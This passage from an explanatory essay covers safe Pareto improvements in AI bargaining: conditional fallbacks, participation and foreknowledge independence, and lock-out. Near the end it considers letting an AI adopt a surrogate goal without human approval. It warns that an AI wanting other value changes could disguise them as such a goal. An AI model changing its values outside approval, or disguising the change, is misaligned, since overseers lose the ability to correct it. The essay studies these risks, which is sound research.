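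Suppose the firms' defaults have clashed, and B can either accept (5, 1) or hold out by offering only outcomes that favour itself. B thinks A will accept (1, 5) with probability q if B holds out. Without a fallback, holding out gives B an expected payoff of 5q - 9(1 - q), or 14q - 9, which is more than 1 only if q is above 5/7. If A guarantees the fallback to (1, 1), holding out gives B 5q + (1 - q), or 1 + 4q, which is more than 1 whenever q is above zero. A's guarantee has removed B's reason to accept (5, 1), and A may end up with 1 instead of 5.

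The proposed repair is to make the fallback conditional. A adds its projection only if B does not respond by making its own offers less favourable. If B holds out because of the fallback, it loses the fallback and risks -9 again. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* first called the original argument's assumptions about beliefs "mild", but since July 2026 it has called them "arguably strong". *Update for readers*, a note on that post, calls the repair promising, but its author is not very confident that it works. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda says that the repair still needs a formal check.

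The repair requires A to know what B would have offered if A had not added the fallback. In a program game, A's program can compute this by running B's program on a different input. Outside this idealised setting, A may see only the offer B actually makes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check afterwards, but B's actions do not show what B would have done in a situation that never arose.

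DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty. If a principal gives its AI a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to it, the other side may need to verify only the change of goal, not how the AI would have responded to every possible program. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, software could also keep an agent's basic commitments separate from the part that renegotiates, so that an inspector could see whether those commitments had changed. Human institutions can do something similar with public rules. For example, DiGiovanni and colleagues mention that countries might write climate bills whose terms depend on other countries' bills.

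### Demands that depend on a label

Even a conditional fallback does not deter an opponent that would not take the fallback anyway. Suppose B refuses to renegotiate with anyone. It swerves against a plain program that always dares, but dares against any program willing to renegotiate. A's renegotiation program then gets -9, when its default alone would have got 5.

DiGiovanni's agenda gives a reason an agent might behave like this. The agent may fear that if it bases its demands on detailed knowledge of its opponent, the opponent will exploit this, as in the disputes over commitment races. It may therefore look only at coarse information, such as whether the opponent uses SPIs.

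A doesn't need to be certain that it will never meet such an opponent, although the theorem assumes this certainty. Being punished lowers A's payoff by 14 points, and falling back from a crash to (1, 1) raises it by 10. If these are the only two cases in which renegotiation makes a difference, A should renegotiate as long as it thinks a rescued clash is at least 1.4 times as likely as a punishment. Nobody has tested whether real opponents would meet that standard.

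### What changes if one side commits first

The proofs change A's program while holding B's fixed. This is reasonable if the firms submit their programs simultaneously and neither choice affects the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that each agent must either think that its own choice gives almost no evidence of what the other will choose, or ignore such evidence. Two copies of the same model might not meet this condition, since each could have good reason to think that the other will choose as it does.

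If A publishes its program first, B can adjust its demands to A's fallback. A may also publish early to influence B. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when one side moves first, but says that he and his colleagues need to check this more precisely. He also speculates that advanced AIs could respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

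The theorem also assumes that each player maximises its expected payoff and knows the other's payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that the result could easily be extended to players with private information by using conditional disclosure, in which programs reveal private facts only to matching programs. The Center leaves open what happens if AIs do not maximise expected payoffs.

### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

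An SPI leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been under their original strategies. But a player that expects a fallback may choose a bolder original strategy. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two conditions that the other player might set for taking part.

An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had the other side not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known, before choosing them, that the other side would not take part. In the agenda's example, an agent satisfies the first condition but not the second, because it demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. The table compares this agent with two others.

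| Agent | Demand if the other side takes part | Demand if the other side unexpectedly refuses | Demand if it knew of the refusal in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies both conditions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfies participation independence only | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Satisfies neither | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Participation independence protects a counterpart deciding whether to take part. If the agent will demand 60% whether or not the counterpart agrees to a fallback, agreeing does not weaken the counterpart's bargaining position. Against the agent in the last row, the counterpart would do better to refuse, because refusing lowers the agent's demand. When both sides submit programs independently, a renegotiation program satisfies participation independence because its owner cannot adjust the default after seeing the other program. When one side moves first, each side might have to promise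 to use the default it would have chosen if the other had been unwilling to renegotiate, and to renegotiate only with those who make the same promise.

DiGiovanni says the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is unclear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it protects against opponents that refuse to renegotiate. If an AI raises its demand from 50% to 60% because it expects a fallback, and then meets an opponent that demands 50% and won't renegotiate, the two crash. Under the Chicken payoffs, the AI gets -9 instead of the 3 it would have got by demanding 50%.

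Renegotiation by both firms in Chicken could also leave both worse off, as a milder crash could. If they are certain to fall back to (1, 1) when both dare, daring is never worse than swerving. Both may then always dare and get 1 each, instead of the expected 2.67 each in the original mixed equilibrium.

These firms satisfy participation independence, because each dares whether or not the other turns out to renegotiate. If A is certain to dare, B still does better with the fallback than without it. But both firms would have dared less often if they had expected no fallback, so they violate foreknowledge independence. This seems a good reason to want foreknowledge independence, the stronger condition, at least when conflict would otherwise have been rare. If the firms were going to crash anyway, the fallback raises each payoff from -9 to 1 without causing extra conflict.

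Foreknowledge independence is also harder to verify. A developer that expected a fallback to be available may have trained its AI to be bolder years before the talks. To detect this, the other side would have to know how the developer would have trained the AI if fallbacks did not exist, which the AI's code does not show.

### Early choices that rule out later agreements

An agent that binds itself before anyone has thought about SPIs may be unable to carry one out later, a problem DiGiovanni calls implementation lock-out. For example, a successor trained never to accept less than 60%, under any procedure, can't fall back to (1, 1) after a clash. An agent could avoid this by fixing its demand but leaving open what happens if the demands clash.

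Rules meant to keep an AI safe could have the same effect. Suppose a developer strictly forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that a war between AIs might wipe out humanity, leaving nobody to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when humans can't be consulted, and thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment. But the developer would need a strict definition of surrogate goals, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could describe the change as one. The exception might also apply too late, since the AI may already have made other bargaining commitments by then.

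Such a rule would still allow some kinds of SPI. A reply to a reader in *Update for readers* explains that an agent can renegotiate within a particular negotiation without changing its goals in general. The developer could therefore keep the rule and still let the AI propose a fallback after a clash.

DiGiovanni uses the term "incentive lock-out" for cases where the agents could still carry out an SPI, but at least one of them no longer wants to. A developer that expects conflict to be harmless could cause this by training its AI to make bolder demands. Other parties that notice may refuse to take part. An agent that waits too long may also lose the opportunity if later research shows that it is harder to make SPIs attractive once one side has moved.

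Committing early to an SPI has its own risks while the theory is unsettled. For example, an agent that published an unconditional fallback before Finnveden's objection might have encouraged opponents to hold out against it. An agent could instead commit only to considering fallbacks that match its counterpart's, and decide the details when it knows more.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but that the possible losses justify trying to make this more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to look for simple warning signs that developers could put on a checklist. Its informal impression is that the models it has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial background. It does not know how well evidence from current models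 will apply to later ones.
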